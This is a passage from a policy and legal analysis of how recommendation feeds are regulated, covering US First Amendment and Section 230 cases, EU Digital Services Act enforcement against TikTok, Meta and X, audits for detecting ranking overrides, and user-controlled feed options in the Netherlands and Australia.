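As a fallback, the companies argued that the law violates their users' right to receive information. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, made a similar argument for teenagers on appeal (Mackey, 2026, *California's "Addictive Feeds" Law Violates Teens' First Amendment Rights*). Davila answered that the law removes nothing from the platforms and that minors can still search.

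This seems to be the weakest part of his ruling. The posts are speech whether or not their order is, and the right to receive concerns the posts. Search also helps only those who know what to look for. A fifteen-year-old in the flooded town can type "flood", but she won't search for a kind of music or a political cause she has never heard of. In 2000 the Supreme Court struck down a law that had led most cable operators to show sexually explicit channels only at night, even though adults could still watch at those hours. Davila distinguished that case because the programmes were undoubtedly protected speech and viewers had no access to them for two thirds of the day. But most posts are undoubtedly protected speech too.

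California's better argument is that its law is limited in scope. A teenager can still follow any account and see its posts, and a parent can restore the full feed. Whether this is enough depends partly on how much harm personalisation does, which courts would have to weigh if they treated the feed as protected speech.

Later in August Davila also refused to suspend the rules while the companies appealed, because they hadn't shown that complying would cause irreparable harm (MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026)). California filed its brief with the appeals court in early October, according to MediaPost's *California To Court* (2026), and the court doesn't seem to have ruled yet. Twenty-four other states, including New York and Texas, had joined a brief in the earlier appeal, so a victory for California would probably bring more such laws.

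Some states are also trying to regulate what feeds contain. NetChoice is challenging an Arkansas law that forbids algorithms and design features that could "cause" a user to commit suicide, buy drugs or develop an eating disorder (MediaPost's *NetChoice To Court* (2026)). A platform can't know in advance which video will have that effect on which user, so the safe course is to stop recommending anything on those subjects, including advice from people who have recovered.

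### If the recommendation is the company's own speech

A company that claims its ranking as its own speech should arguably be liable for the harm the ranking does, but American law has mostly shielded companies from that liability. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. If a user posts a libel on Facebook, the victim can sue the user but not Facebook.

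*Anderson v. TikTok* concerned Nylah Anderson, a ten-year-old girl from Pennsylvania. According to her mother's lawsuit, TikTok's For You feed showed her a video of the "Blackout Challenge", in which people choke themselves until they pass out, and she died trying it. In August 2024 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, let the case go ahead. It read Section 230 as protecting a service from lawsuits over other people's speech, but not over its own. The Supreme Court had just said in *Moody* that platforms speak when they curate, so the Third Circuit concluded, in a passage quoted by TeachPrivacy, that the recommendation was "TikTok's own 'expressive activity,' and thus its first-party speech". The judges suggested that the answer might differ if Nylah had found the video by searching.

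Six months later another appeals court reached the opposite conclusion. Dylann Roof murdered nine people at a Black church in Charleston in 2015. The daughter of one victim, the Reverend Clementa Pinckney, argued that Facebook's algorithm had helped to radicalise Roof. Judge Barbara Keenan wrote that her claims challenged how the algorithm "sorts, arranges, and distributes third-party content", and that Section 230 barred them because they treated Facebook as a publisher (Bloomberg Law's *Meta Wins Section 230 Suit Brought by Hate Crime Victim's Child* (2025)). The court also held that the complaint failed under South Carolina law, as Meta (2025) pointed out when it asked the Supreme Court not to hear the case. The justices turned it down in October 2025. The law professor Eric Goldman notes in *Section 230 Still Works in the Fourth Circuit (For Now)* that TikTok had already dropped its own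 Supreme Court appeal in *Anderson*. The conflict between the two courts therefore remains.

The ruling in the Charleston case, *M.P. v. Meta*, seems closer to the words of the statute. An editor who prints a reader's letter makes her own choice and also publishes someone else's words. The First Amendment can protect the choice while Section 230 covers the words. The *Anderson* court treats the two protections as alternatives, although "speech" needn't mean the same in a constitution and in a statute about liability. Goldman rejects *Anderson* outright in *Bonkers Opinion Repeals Section 230 In the Third Circuit*. McBrien (2024), in *In Anderson v. TikTok, the Third Circuit Applies Questionable First Amendment Reasoning*, also doubts the court's reasoning but approves of the result, because he thinks the suit was about TikTok's own design.

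Judge Allison Rushing, who partly dissented in *M.P.*, drew a finer distinction, treating "recommending that a user join a group" or connect with someone as Facebook's own speech (MediaPost's *Shooting Victim's Family Asks SCOTUS To Revive Claims Against Meta*). The majority replied that the complaint named no specific hate group that Facebook had recommended to Roof. Her distinction is appealing because a suggestion to join a group contains a statement that no user wrote. But a company could avoid it by removing the words "suggested for you" and putting the group's posts directly into the feed.

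The two legal questions combine in four ways:

| | Ranking is the company's expression | Ranking is not its expression |
|---|---|---|
| Section 230 covers ranking | Hard to regulate and hard to sue: Meta's position | Open to regulation, but hard to sue |
| Section 230 doesn't cover ranking | Hard to regulate, but open to lawsuits: *Anderson* | Open to both: EPIC's position |

Meta's position is consistent, though it gives the company the benefit of both protections. Congress, which wrote Section 230 before personalised feeds existed, should decide whether a platform deserves that much protection.

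Losing Section 230 wouldn't make a company liable for every bad recommendation. Anderson's mother still has to prove that TikTok was at fault and that this caused the death, and TikTok can raise the defences that any speaker has. The larger risk is to other people's speech. *Anderson, Algorithms, and Section 230 After NetChoice* warns that the ruling may turn platforms' free-speech victory into a source of liability. If a platform can be sued for recommending a video but not for leaving it out, it will leave out more videos, including those that warn children about the Blackout Challenge.

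The addiction lawsuits may force an answer. In August 2026 the appeals court for California said that Section 230 can be a defence to liability but gives no immunity from being sued (Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*). Meta therefore couldn't use the statute to appeal before trial. The same month, Meta asked the Supreme Court to review a Nevada case about addictive design, arguing that both the First Amendment and Section 230 bar the suit (MediaPost's *Meta To SCOTUS* (2026)). For now, a family can sue over a recommendation in Pennsylvania but probably not in South Carolina.

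### Pluralism as a state's duty

Under *Moody*, the state could not pursue a better balance of views, but in Europe it has to protect that balance. In *Informationsverein Lentia* (1993), the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Austria's broadcasting monopoly and called the state the "ultimate guarantor" of pluralism. In 2012 it ruled against Italy for granting a television company a licence but leaving it without frequencies for years. In *NIT v. Moldova* (2022), it accepted the withdrawal of a channel's licence for persistently one-sided news, a penalty that American courts would hardly allow against a newspaper or a website.

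These cases don't carry over easily to feeds, which differ from user to user, and the Court hasn't asked any government to try.

A state that does intervene must pass a three-part test, which Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights and Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights set out in similar terms. Suppose a government wants feeds to show more local news.

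- Legality: A law must state the duty clearly enough for a company to know what to do. China's requirement to spread "positive energy" would fail here, because an official can make it mean almost anything.
- Legitimate aim: The law must serve a purpose that the treaty lists, such as public health, national security or the rights of others. Neither treaty lists pluralism by name, but the European Court has accepted it as part of protecting other people's rights. A wish to help the governing party would not do.
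- Necessity: The law must answer a real need and restrict expression no more than that need requires. A setting that lets users ask for local news would pass more easily than a fixed quota in every feed.

European judges can reach the third step without first deciding whether a ranking is a message. In *Autronic v. Switzerland* (1990), a satellite television case, the Court held that Article 10 protects the means of sending and receiving information as well as its content. A Strasbourg judge ruling on California's law could therefore weigh the interests of the company, the posters and the teenagers against the harm to children. An American judge who decides that the feed isn't expressive may never do this weighing. The European method is better suited to a conflict between three parties, but its results are harder to predict.

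The treaties bind states directly and companies only indirectly. In 2018 David Kaye, then the UN's Special Rapporteur on freedom of expression, proposed that platforms base their content rules on the same standards. Those standards make sense for removals and for overrides that push down a particular account, but they can't govern ordinary ranking, because no company could show that it was necessary to rank a post fortieth instead of thirty-ninth.

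In a second report that year, on artificial intelligence, Kaye raised the right to hold opinions. The Covenant allows no restriction of this right, so the three-part test doesn't apply. Kaye suggested that curation raises new questions about which inducements interfere with forming an opinion. The Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers, which represents the governments of its member states, warned in 2019 that fine-grained algorithmic persuasion could affect people's ability to decide for themselves. The evidence so far fits poorly with such an absolute right. The X experiment of 2023 moved users' priorities by a few percentage points, as newspapers and campaign speeches also do. Courts would need a way to tell manipulation from persuasion, and there is none in Kaye's report or the Committee's warning.

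The international bodies are more cautious about remedies than their warnings suggest. Irene Khan, Kaye's successor, argued in 2021 that states should regulate transparency, fair procedures and companies' attention to human rights, but not viewpoints. A 2018 Council of Europe recommendation asks governments to encourage platforms to study how their systems affect the range of media people see, and to improve that range. These texts are not binding and matter mainly because courts cite them and governments borrow from them.

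### Speech without reach

In April 2023 Twitter summed up its moderation policy as "freedom of speech, not freedom of reach". The platform would leave some hateful posts up but make them harder to find. Under *Appleby*, the slogan is mostly right about what users can demand of a company.

Freedom of expression includes reach when the state limits it. If a government ordered every platform to rank the government's critics below hundredth place, the critics could still post, but hardly anyone would read them. No court in a free country should accept the defence that the order affected only their reach. It is still unclear whether a private company can be powerful enough for the same principle to apply.

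In 2017 the Supreme Court described social media as the "modern public square". In *Supreme Court Gives Ominous Forecast for State Laws Regulating Social Media*, Fitzhenry (2024) calls it a paradox that after *Moody* this public square is private. A politician whom Facebook, Instagram and YouTube all demote may lose more voters than if a town council banned her from its main street. Even if she opens an account on another platform, her audience won't move there with her.

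Platforms can reply that they have no power to fine or imprison anyone, and that they have never had exclusive power over speech. Users have left X for Bluesky and Threads, and they still have websites, email and the press. A more serious objection is that if a dominant feed must treat everyone fairly, an official has to decide what is fair, and that official's desire for re-election may influence the decision. The Federal Trade Commission head's letter questioning Apple's choice of news shows how quickly a demand for balance can become a demand for better coverage of one's own side.

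This objection counts against letting governments dictate the order of posts, but it has less force against rules of procedure. In 2021 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that Facebook may ban posts that the law allows, but that it must tell users when it removes a post, give reasons and let them respond. It generally has to hear the user before it suspends an account. The judges balanced the users' freedom of expression against the company's freedom to run its business, and largely let Facebook set its own standards for hate speech. A user can enforce such a duty without any official judging her opinions, but only if she knows that something has happened to her post, and users often don't know when a post has been demoted.

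## How disclosure, risk assessment and audits work

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires a platform that demotes a post for breaking its rules to tell the author and give reasons. But most posts near the bottom of a feed have broken no rule and are there only because other posts scored higher. Platforms don't have to explain this to their authors.

The DSA requires all online platforms, except those run by small firms, to explain the main criteria they use to rank content. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as Facebook, TikTok, X and YouTube, must also assess and reduce the risks their systems create, pay for an outside audit and give researchers data. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these additional duties.

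### Explaining the criteria

Article 27 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires a platform to describe the "main parameters" of its recommender system in its terms and conditions. The platform must use plain language to name the most significant criteria, give reasons for their relative importance and list any settings that let users change them. The law firm Freshfields mentions watch history, time spent, location and user ratings as possible parameters.

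The company writes this description itself, and it can be accurate but uninformative. For example, "We consider how people react to a post" would have been true of Facebook both when an angry emoji counted as five likes and after the company cut that weight to zero. The DSA requires companies to give reasons, but not numbers such as these weights. A 2023 article on Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law blog, said the value of Article 27 would depend on how it was interpreted.

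The teacher who posted the flood picture on X might learn from such a text that the feed favours posts likely to get replies and holds back spam, but not that a spam detector had flagged her picture or how much certainty a flag required. Few users read terms and conditions, so the most likely readers are regulators, journalists and people who post for a living.

A company may not have to mention an override in its description. If staff rank one account's posts slightly higher, most users' feeds hardly change, and the company can argue that the override isn't a main parameter. That argument would be harder to make for a multiplier of 1,000 that pushes the owner's posts into millions of feeds.

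### Assessing and reducing risks

Article 34 requires the largest platforms to assess "systemic risks" once a year, and also before they launch a feature that could change those risks greatly. The law lists four groups:

- the spread of illegal content
- harm to fundamental rights, including freedom of expression and the pluralism of the media
- harm to public debate, elections and public security
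- harm to minors, public health and people's physical and mental well-being.

For each risk, the company must consider how the design of its recommender system affects it. Article 35 then requires measures that are reasonable, proportionate and effective, and the company must take their effect on fundamental rights into account. Both the ranking and the measures meant to correct it can therefore put freedom of expression at risk. For example, a platform that demotes every post about vaccines to stop false claims should take into account the doctors' posts it also demoted.

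The company sends the assessment to the Commission and later publishes a version without confidential details. The public first saw the August 2023 assessments in November 2024, and a feed may have changed many times by then.

TikTok's 2025 risk assessment shows how little such a document can prove. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines how the assessment treats "Concentrated Content", TikTok's term for many similar videos in a row. The company concedes that watching them may harm people even if every video follows the rules. But it rates this risk and several others, such as extended use and social comparison, as a single category. It rates the category's severity "Medium-High" and its probability "Likely", which makes the risk "Medium-High" before safeguards. After safeguards, it rates the risk "Medium".

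The drop from "Medium-High" to "Medium" depends on how well the safeguards work. The main one is dispersion, software that avoids recommending a series of similar videos. TikTok doesn't disclose how much repetition it tolerates. It cites removals of videos that broke its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges as evidence for the lower rating. Isola objects that dispersion deals with videos that break no rule, so the number of removals can't show whether a user still gets a fifth video on the same theme. TikTok evaluates the tools it offers users by how many people adopt them rather than by what the tools achieve.

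A more useful figure would be the length of a run. If the chance that another sad video comes next is always p, an unbroken run lasts on average:

1 ÷ (1 − p) videos

That gives two videos when p is 0.5, five when it is 0.8 and a hundred when it is 0.99. TikTok could report p for users with and without dispersion.

TikTok may already have had data comparing users with and without a safeguard. In *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, Martin (2026) recalls an internal TikTok review, reported by Bloomberg, about design changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. TikTok had withheld the changes from a control group of about 10 per cent of its users. The group included Chase Nasca, whose feed had repeatedly shown him videos about sadness and suicide before he killed himself in February 2022, aged 16. Withholding a safeguard from teenagers is hard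 to defend, but a company that has run such a comparison should include the results in its risk assessment.

### The yearly audit

Article 37 makes each of these companies hire an independent firm every year to check whether it has met its duties under the DSA. The auditor gets documents, data and access to staff, and gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. The last two come with recommendations, and the company has a month to adopt them or explain why it won't. The company sends the full report to the Commission and the national regulator, and publishes an edited version.

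The Commission's audit rules, published on EUR-Lex, require "reasonable" assurance, which means the auditor should be highly but not absolutely confident that no error or omission has gone undetected. Financial auditors use the same standard, and large accountancy firms did most of the first DSA audits. But in a financial audit, accountants can check a company's books against bank statements and agreed rules on what counts as income. There are no comparable rules on how many sad videos in a row are too many, or how much a feed may amplify one political party. An auditor can confirm that TikTok followed a procedure when it rated a risk "Medium" without being able to judge whether that rating is right.

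The company also chooses and pays its auditor. To limit this conflict of interest, the DSA bars firms that have recently done certain other work for the company and requires a change of auditor after ten years. Audits can also miss rapid changes. X changed its weight for "not interested" four times between August and early December 2026, so an auditor who examined one week's settings would have missed most of the changes.

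### Data for researchers

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers two kinds of access to platform data, so they can test a feed without relying on what the company has written about it. Those who study systemic risks in the EU can get public data, such as posts and view counts, directly from the platform. For internal data, researchers from universities and similar bodies apply to a national regulator, often the Irish one because many large platforms have their European headquarters in Ireland. The regulator checks their independence, funding and data security, then asks the platform for the data. The platform may object that sharing it would expose trade secrets or weaken security, but it has to propose an alternative.

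X made even public data hard for researchers to get. Its terms banned them from collecting posts automatically, and its application procedure was, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*, "fraught with obstacles". On 5 December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million for this and two other breaches, in its first non-compliance decision under the DSA. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) lists the other breaches as a paid blue checkmark that misled users about who was verified and an unreliable archive of advertisements.

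Musk responded by closing the Commission's advertising account on X, although the Commission had stopped advertising there two years earlier (MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA*). X submitted a plan, which the Commission accepted in mid-July 2026. X promised to process applications faster, provide public data free of charge and stop forbidding eligible researchers to collect it. It has until about mid-January 2027 to do so and must then submit an independent audit. The Board for Digital Services, made up of national regulators, had found the plan insufficient, mainly because of the audit measures, but the Commission accepted it after clarifying several points (European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026).

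In October 2025 the European Commission accused Meta and TikTok of making public data too hard to obtain. Meta denied any breach. TikTok replied that the demands conflicted with EU privacy law. That is a reasonable objection for some data, but it doesn't justify withholding the view count of a public video.

Researchers can't tell from public data what each person was shown, which is the main question about a feed, so the TikTok audits of 2026 had to work from view counts. Researchers could settle more questions with internal data, including the results of experiments that the platform ran on its own users. But the right to access this data covers only research on risks in the EU, so Americans who want to know whether TikTok suppressed posts about Minneapolis can't rely on it.

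*Regulating high-reach AI* (2024) argues that the effect of the DSA's transparency rules depends heavily on the bodies that oversee them. This seems right, because a user can do little with a risk assessment, while a regulator can compare it with the company's internal test results and impose a fine if the two don't match.

### Accusations and decisions

The Commission's preliminary findings are closer to an indictment than a verdict, though news reports often treat them as verdicts. The company can read the Commission's files and reply in writing, and the Commission consults the Board. If the Commission then confirms its view, it can adopt a decision fining the company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, IT-Online reports. The company can challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

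| Date | Company | Subject | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 December 2025 | X | Checkmarks, advertising archive, researchers' access | Decision, €120 million fine |
| 26 January 2026 | X | Grok's features on X; recommender system | Investigation |
| February 2026 | TikTok | Infinite scroll, autoplay, personalised recommendations | Preliminary findings |
| July 2026 | Meta | The same features, and notifications, on Facebook and Instagram | Preliminary findings |
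| 24 July 2026 | TikTok | Safety of minors' accounts | Preliminary findings |
| 6 November 2026 | TikTok | "Rabbit holes" in the For You feed | Preliminary findings |

None of the cases about recommender systems seems to have reached a decision yet. The fine on X had nothing to do with how the platform orders posts.

In January 2026, six days after X released its rewritten ranking code, the European Commission extended an investigation it opened in 2023 to examine how X manages the risks of its recommender system, including the switch to one based on Grok. A separate investigation covers Grok's own features, including the creation of sexualised images of real people. Part of that investigation is whether X assessed the features' risks before launching them, according to the Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026).

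The Meta findings concern features that keep people scrolling, including personalised recommendations (MediaPost's *EU Commission Report Finds Instagram, Facebook Violate Digital Services Act* (2026)), so they overlap with the TikTok cases. July's case against TikTok included the complaint that the For You feed can recommend videos by 16- and 17-year-olds to any user (IDPC's *European Commission preliminary finds TikTok in breach of Digital Services Act* (2026)).

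The November findings examine the ranking itself in the most detail. The Commission objects that the more a user interacts with one kind of video, the more of it TikTok recommends, even when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image (European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*). Investigators analysed around 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists and psychiatrists, deliberately choosing ones that were legal and allowed by TikTok's rules. They also used internal documents. They concluded that dispersion doesn't work, that refreshing the feed helps only briefly and that tapping "not interested" stops helping after a while. The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on what users explicitly ask for and less on how long they watch.

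TikTok called these findings "fundamentally inaccurate" (Euronews, *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' For You feed*, 2026). In February it had called the findings on addictive design "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Gizmodo, *EU Says TikTok's Addictive Design Likely Violates the Law*).

One official told reporters that the investigators hadn't needed the exact algorithm. That is plausible, since repeated tests can show what a feed does even if the testers never see the code. But 20,000 videos could come from thousands of accounts or from a few dozen, and a few dozen would provide much weaker evidence. The Commission keeps its testing methods secret so that platforms can't game them. Outside scientists can't yet check the evidence, though TikTok can.

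### The French criminal inquiry

The Paris prosecutor opened a preliminary criminal inquiry into X in January 2025 after several people reported possible bias in its algorithm, and investigators searched X's Paris offices in February 2026 (Public Sénat's *Zones grises de l’information* (2026)). The inquiry has since grown to include sexual deepfakes made with Grok and suspected complicity in distributing child sexual abuse images.

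Musk didn't appear when prosecutors summoned him on 20 April. On 7 May the prosecutor's office announced that it had handed the case to investigating judges. It asked them to place Musk, the former chief executive Linda Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation (Reuters, *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X*, 2026). Under French law, judges take this step when they see serious evidence against a suspect. It isn't a conviction, and the case may never reach trial. In late August Johanna Brousse, who heads the prosecutor's cybercrime section, was still calling for the judges to place Musk under formal investigation (Noude, *Elon Musk*, 2026).

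Musk has called the inquiry "politically motivated". X said in July 2025 that it had refused to hand over its recommendation algorithm, partly because it believed the experts who would examine the algorithm were hostile to the company. X had some reason to ask who the experts were, but that concern is a reason to appoint neutral experts rather than to withhold the algorithm.

The original suspicion was of tampering with a data-processing system, an offence that legislators created mainly with hackers in mind. It isn't obvious that a company can commit it by changing its own software. Prosecutors would also have to prove intent, and measurements of a feed can't do that alone. But prosecutors can seize messages and question staff under compulsion, and a message ordering a boost would be better evidence than any statistic.

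### Two rules for the media

The DSA mentions media pluralism as one risk among many. Two other laws protect news organisations more directly.

Germany's Interstate Media Treaty has applied since November 2020 to "media intermediaries", services such as search engines and social networks that select and present other people's journalism. Those with more than a million monthly users in Germany must explain in understandable language the main criteria they use to select and order content, how they weight these criteria and how their algorithms work, and must publish this information. Intermediaries with a particularly strong influence on whether people notice journalism may not discriminate against it. They break this rule if they systematically depart from their published criteria, for or against an outlet, without a good reason, or if the criteria themselves systematically and unfairly hinder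 an outlet.

This is closer to a ban on secret overrides than anything in the DSA. A search engine that quietly pushed one newspaper down would break the rule by departing from its own criteria. But the newspaper normally has to bring the complaint, and it may not know that it has been pushed down.

In an early case, Google began in late 2020 to show information from the German health ministry's website in a prominent box when people searched for illnesses. The media regulator for Hamburg and Schleswig-Holstein opened proceedings. Before these had finished, a private health site sued, and a Munich court stopped the arrangement under competition law in February 2021. A government that gets the top place for its own site gains some control over what citizens read, even though its information may well be good.

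The German duties may be hard to enforce now. In a 2023 case about an Austrian law, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a member state can't impose general duties on platforms based in another member state. Google, Meta and TikTok have their European headquarters in Ireland.

Article 18 of the European Media Freedom Act, which has applied across the EU since August 2025, lets a news organisation declare to a very large platform that it is editorially independent, discloses its owners, accepts editorial standards and doesn't publish AI-generated content without human review. If the platform accepts the declaration, it must give reasons before it removes the organisation's content or makes it less visible for breaking the platform's terms, and it must normally give the organisation 24 hours to reply.

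The rule would help a newspaper whose war photograph a platform was about to remove under a ban on nudity. It wouldn't have helped *Mother Jones*, because Meta reduced political content by changing the ranking for everyone, rather than by penalizing the magazine for breaking a rule. The rule also exempts measures that platforms take under the DSA's risk duties. A platform may therefore not have to warn a newspaper before demoting its report as a risk to public debate, although this is where a warning would matter most.

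### The case against these rules

Critics object that the risks are defined so vaguely that companies will suppress lawful speech to be safe. A platform could be fined billions for doing too little about "public debate" or "well-being", but it is much less likely to be fined for demoting a few thousand harmless posts. The DSA requires companies to consider freedom of expression, but regulators have acted far more visibly against rabbit holes than against excessive demotion.

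The TikTok case shows how this could go wrong. Suppose 40 of a teenager's next 100 videos are about depression, and 12 of those come from people who have recovered. If TikTok limits the subject to 10 videos and its software can't tell these helpful videos from the rest, she will see about three of them. The Commission says the case isn't about removing content, and its preferred remedy is to ask users what they want, which doesn't require judging each video. But a worried company may find it easier to cap the whole subject.

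Another objection is that officials gain influence over what people read. In August 2024 Thierry Breton, then the EU commissioner in charge of the DSA, wrote to Musk shortly before Musk interviewed Donald Trump live on X. Breton warned against amplifying harmful content and mentioned the open proceedings against X. The Commission said he hadn't agreed the letter's timing or wording with its president. The letter to Apple from the head of the Federal Trade Commission came from the other side of politics, but it also applied pressure through a hint from someone who could investigate the company. Formal DSA decisions are less worrying, because the Commission has to give reasons and a court can overturn them.

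PPC Land's *Brussels targets TikTok's scroll trap with landmark DSA case* reports that the United States government has called the European rules censorship and threatened tariffs over them. Before the fine on X, Vice-President JD Vance said the EU was punishing the company for refusing to censor. Later that month, the State Department barred Breton and four campaigners against online hate and disinformation from entering the country. The Commission answered that the fine concerned transparency and had nothing to do with censorship. It condemned the entry bans and said the EU has a sovereign right to regulate its own market.

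The Commission has the stronger argument on the fine. X can comply without removing or demoting any posts, and giving researchers data makes it easier to find out whether anyone is censoring. The American criticism is stronger against the November findings, because they concern lawful videos and the Commission does want people to see fewer of them in a row. The Commission's best defence is that it is judging repetition rather than opinion, but that defence would be weaker if the Commission applied the same reasoning to a run of political videos.

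Companies also warn that disclosure helps manipulators, as publishing the exact cut-offs for spam would. The Commission keeps its test methods secret for the same reason. The DSA mostly avoids the problem by giving the public a summary and reserving the details for regulators, auditors and approved researchers, although the risk of leaks grows as more people get access.

### What it would take to find an override

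Suppose an employee raises one politician's scores by half for the four days before an election. A yearly audit that examines written procedures would almost certainly miss this. An auditor would first need a log of real feeds showing the predictions, weights and adjustments for each post, and the order the user saw. The auditor could then recompute the scores and compare them with those the system used. In this example, the first two posts have the August scores from X's formula, and the third is the politician's.

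| Post | Recomputed score | Score used | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landscape | 0.060 | 0.060 | 1.0 |
| Remark about parking | 0.115 | 0.115 | 1.0 |
| Politician's speech | 0.090 | 0.135 | 1.5 |

The speech came first when it should have come second. One such ratio could be a bug, but if every post by the same author has a ratio of 1.5, somebody probably set it.

Spot checks would rarely catch a boost this short. An auditor who examined the feed on 30 randomly chosen days of the year would have only a 29 per cent chance of including at least one of the four days of the boost. The platform would therefore have to keep logs all year, but the auditor wouldn't need to examine all of them. If the boost affected one in 10,000 of the logged feeds, a random sample of 30,000 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one affected feed. A computer can recompute that many feeds quickly.

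The company produces the log, so the auditor needs independent evidence to check it against. Volunteers could record their own feeds, as participants in the 2023 study of X did, and the auditor could compare those recordings with the log. The auditor would also need the history of every setting, including those stored outside the main code, showing who made and who approved each change.

Some interventions would still pass the audit. If a company rejects every new version of its ranking that lowers the owner's view counts, the scores will match the formula, because the favouritism lies in the choice of formula. To detect this, the auditor would need records of the versions that staff tested and dropped, and their reasons. The Commission has shown it can demand such records. In January 2025 it ordered X to preserve internal documents about changes to its recommender system for the rest of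 the year.

An override isn't necessarily illegal. A flood warning that staff push to the top would produce the same kind of ratio as the politician's speech. A law could require platforms to keep a register of overrides, with the date, the purpose and the person who approved each one. An auditor could then look for boosts that appear in the log but not in the register.

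## How users and outside parties can choose the ranking

A register of overrides would help an auditor, but it wouldn't let anyone change what they see. Some newer measures give users, or someone they choose, some control over the ranking. The table lists these measures from the smallest transfer of control to the largest.

| Option | What the user decides | What the platform still decides |
|---|---|---|
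| Topic settings | Which subjects to see more or less of | How much a request counts |
| Feed without profiling | Whether predictions about them shape the feed | What order to use instead, and where to put the switch |
| Lasting choice of default | Which feed opens each time | How each feed orders its posts |
| Ranking by an outside party | Who ranks the posts | What data the outsider gets |

### Telling Facebook what to show

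On 13 October 2026 Facebook began letting people type what they want to see, using a tool called "Your Algorithm" (Hutchinson, 2026, *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*). Users can also add or remove topics, and the tool covers both the main feed and short videos. When someone taps "Not interested", Facebook may ask what they disliked. Instagram has a similar list of topics, which it first fills in from the person's activity, according to Social Media Today.

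Meta combines these requests with what it has learned from behaviour, but it hasn't published the formula. Combining the two was also difficult when the company built its "Show more" and "Show less" buttons. Meta (2022) explained that its ranking already used thousands of signals and that likes and other interactions supplied billions of examples. Explicit requests were much rarer, so a model had less to learn from.

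A user's request to see less of something can lose its effect, as an invented example shows. Suppose a woman asks for fewer disaster videos, and Facebook deducts 0.10 from the score of each one. A video that would have scored 0.30 drops to 0.20, below a local news post at 0.25. Then the river floods, and she watches a dozen videos to find out whether her road is open. The system now predicts more interest and gives the next disaster video 0.40. After the deduction, it scores 0.30 and again ranks above the local news post, although she never withdrew her request.

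Trattner (2026), who studies news recommenders, objects to this design in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* He wants an explicit pause or removal to last for its stated period unless the user changes it, while a softer "show less" could keep adapting. He also wants platforms to say what they will show instead. As a simple test, he suggests checking whether an excluded topic comes back early.

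Trattner's rule would need good labels. If the woman had excluded disasters altogether, a strict filter might hide the flood warning, though she could still find it by searching. Even so, a firm exclusion that sometimes hides too much seems better than a request whose effect on the ranking nobody outside Meta knows.

On Threads, another Meta network, users can make a request to the algorithm, which lasts three days, by writing a post that begins "Dear Algo". PPC Land's *Meta lets Threads users boss the algorithm around for three days* notes that Meta didn't say how it weighs these requests or what happens if two of them conflict. Because the posts are public, a person who asks for fewer posts about an illness also reveals that the illness is on their mind.

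### A feed without profiling

Article 38 of the DSA requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't rely on profiling, the automated use of personal data to predict things like a person's interests. That version doesn't have to be chronological. The Rundown AI's *Australia wants users to choose whether their default feed is personalized* reports that TikTok's European version shows popular local and global videos. TikTok still decides what counts as popular and how large an area counts as local.

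Article 27 also requires platforms that offer several ways of ordering content to let users reach the choice directly and easily. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, sued Meta over this in 2025. Instagram's chronological feed was behind the Instagram logo, and Facebook's was in a separate menu, according to Neowin's *Meta must stop forcing algorithmic feeds on users, court rules*. Users also couldn't make the choice permanent.

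On 2 October 2025 an Amsterdam judge ruled that Meta had broken Article 27 and gave it two weeks to change its apps. The group had wanted the change before the Dutch election of 29 October. Meta said it could not meet the deadline and, according to the Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2025), asked to suspend the order until 31 January 2026. The court granted a limited postponement, so the old design was still in use during the election.

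Most Dutch users have had a lasting choice between Meta's profiled feed and a chronological one since January 2026. Bits of Freedom (2026) reports that Meta dropped its substantive objections one working day before the appeal hearing and disputed only procedural points. Its main procedural argument was that the case hadn't been urgent, according to EDRi's *Court again rules in favour of Bits of Freedom*. The appeal court upheld the order on 10 March. Meta said it would challenge the ruling further (Reuters' *Dutch court upholds ruling forcing Meta to offer chronological feeds* (2026)). The result isn't final because these were preliminary proceedings.

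DSA Observatory's *Ineffective by design* (2026) treats the case as a model for private enforcement. Within months, a small group won a national court order to change the feed itself, while the European Commission's cases about recommender systems are still open. But Meta changed its apps only for the Netherlands, so users elsewhere may need to bring their own lawsuits.

### Australia's choice of default

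On 8 September 2026 the Australian government published a draft law with a plan called "My Feed, My Way". Platforms would have to notify new and existing users over 16 and ask whether their default feed should show personalised recommendations or the friends and creators they follow. "This is not about giving government control, it is about giving people control," says the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, in the Prime Minister of Australia's *My feed, My Way* (2026).

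Parliament passed the law on 25 November, after the government won the Greens' support by letting users sue platforms for damages (Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* (2026)). The maximum penalty for a breach is A$109.2 million or 5 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The minister has announced a 12-month transition.

No new button has appeared yet. GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026) explains that the law lets the communications minister decide which services must offer the choice and how it must work, and that her department is still consulting on those rules. The order of posts in the followed-accounts feed is also unsettled. The Nightly's *Social media laws* described the feed as chronological, but the government's statement says only whose posts it will contain. A platform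 might be able to rank posts from followed accounts by predicted replies and still comply.

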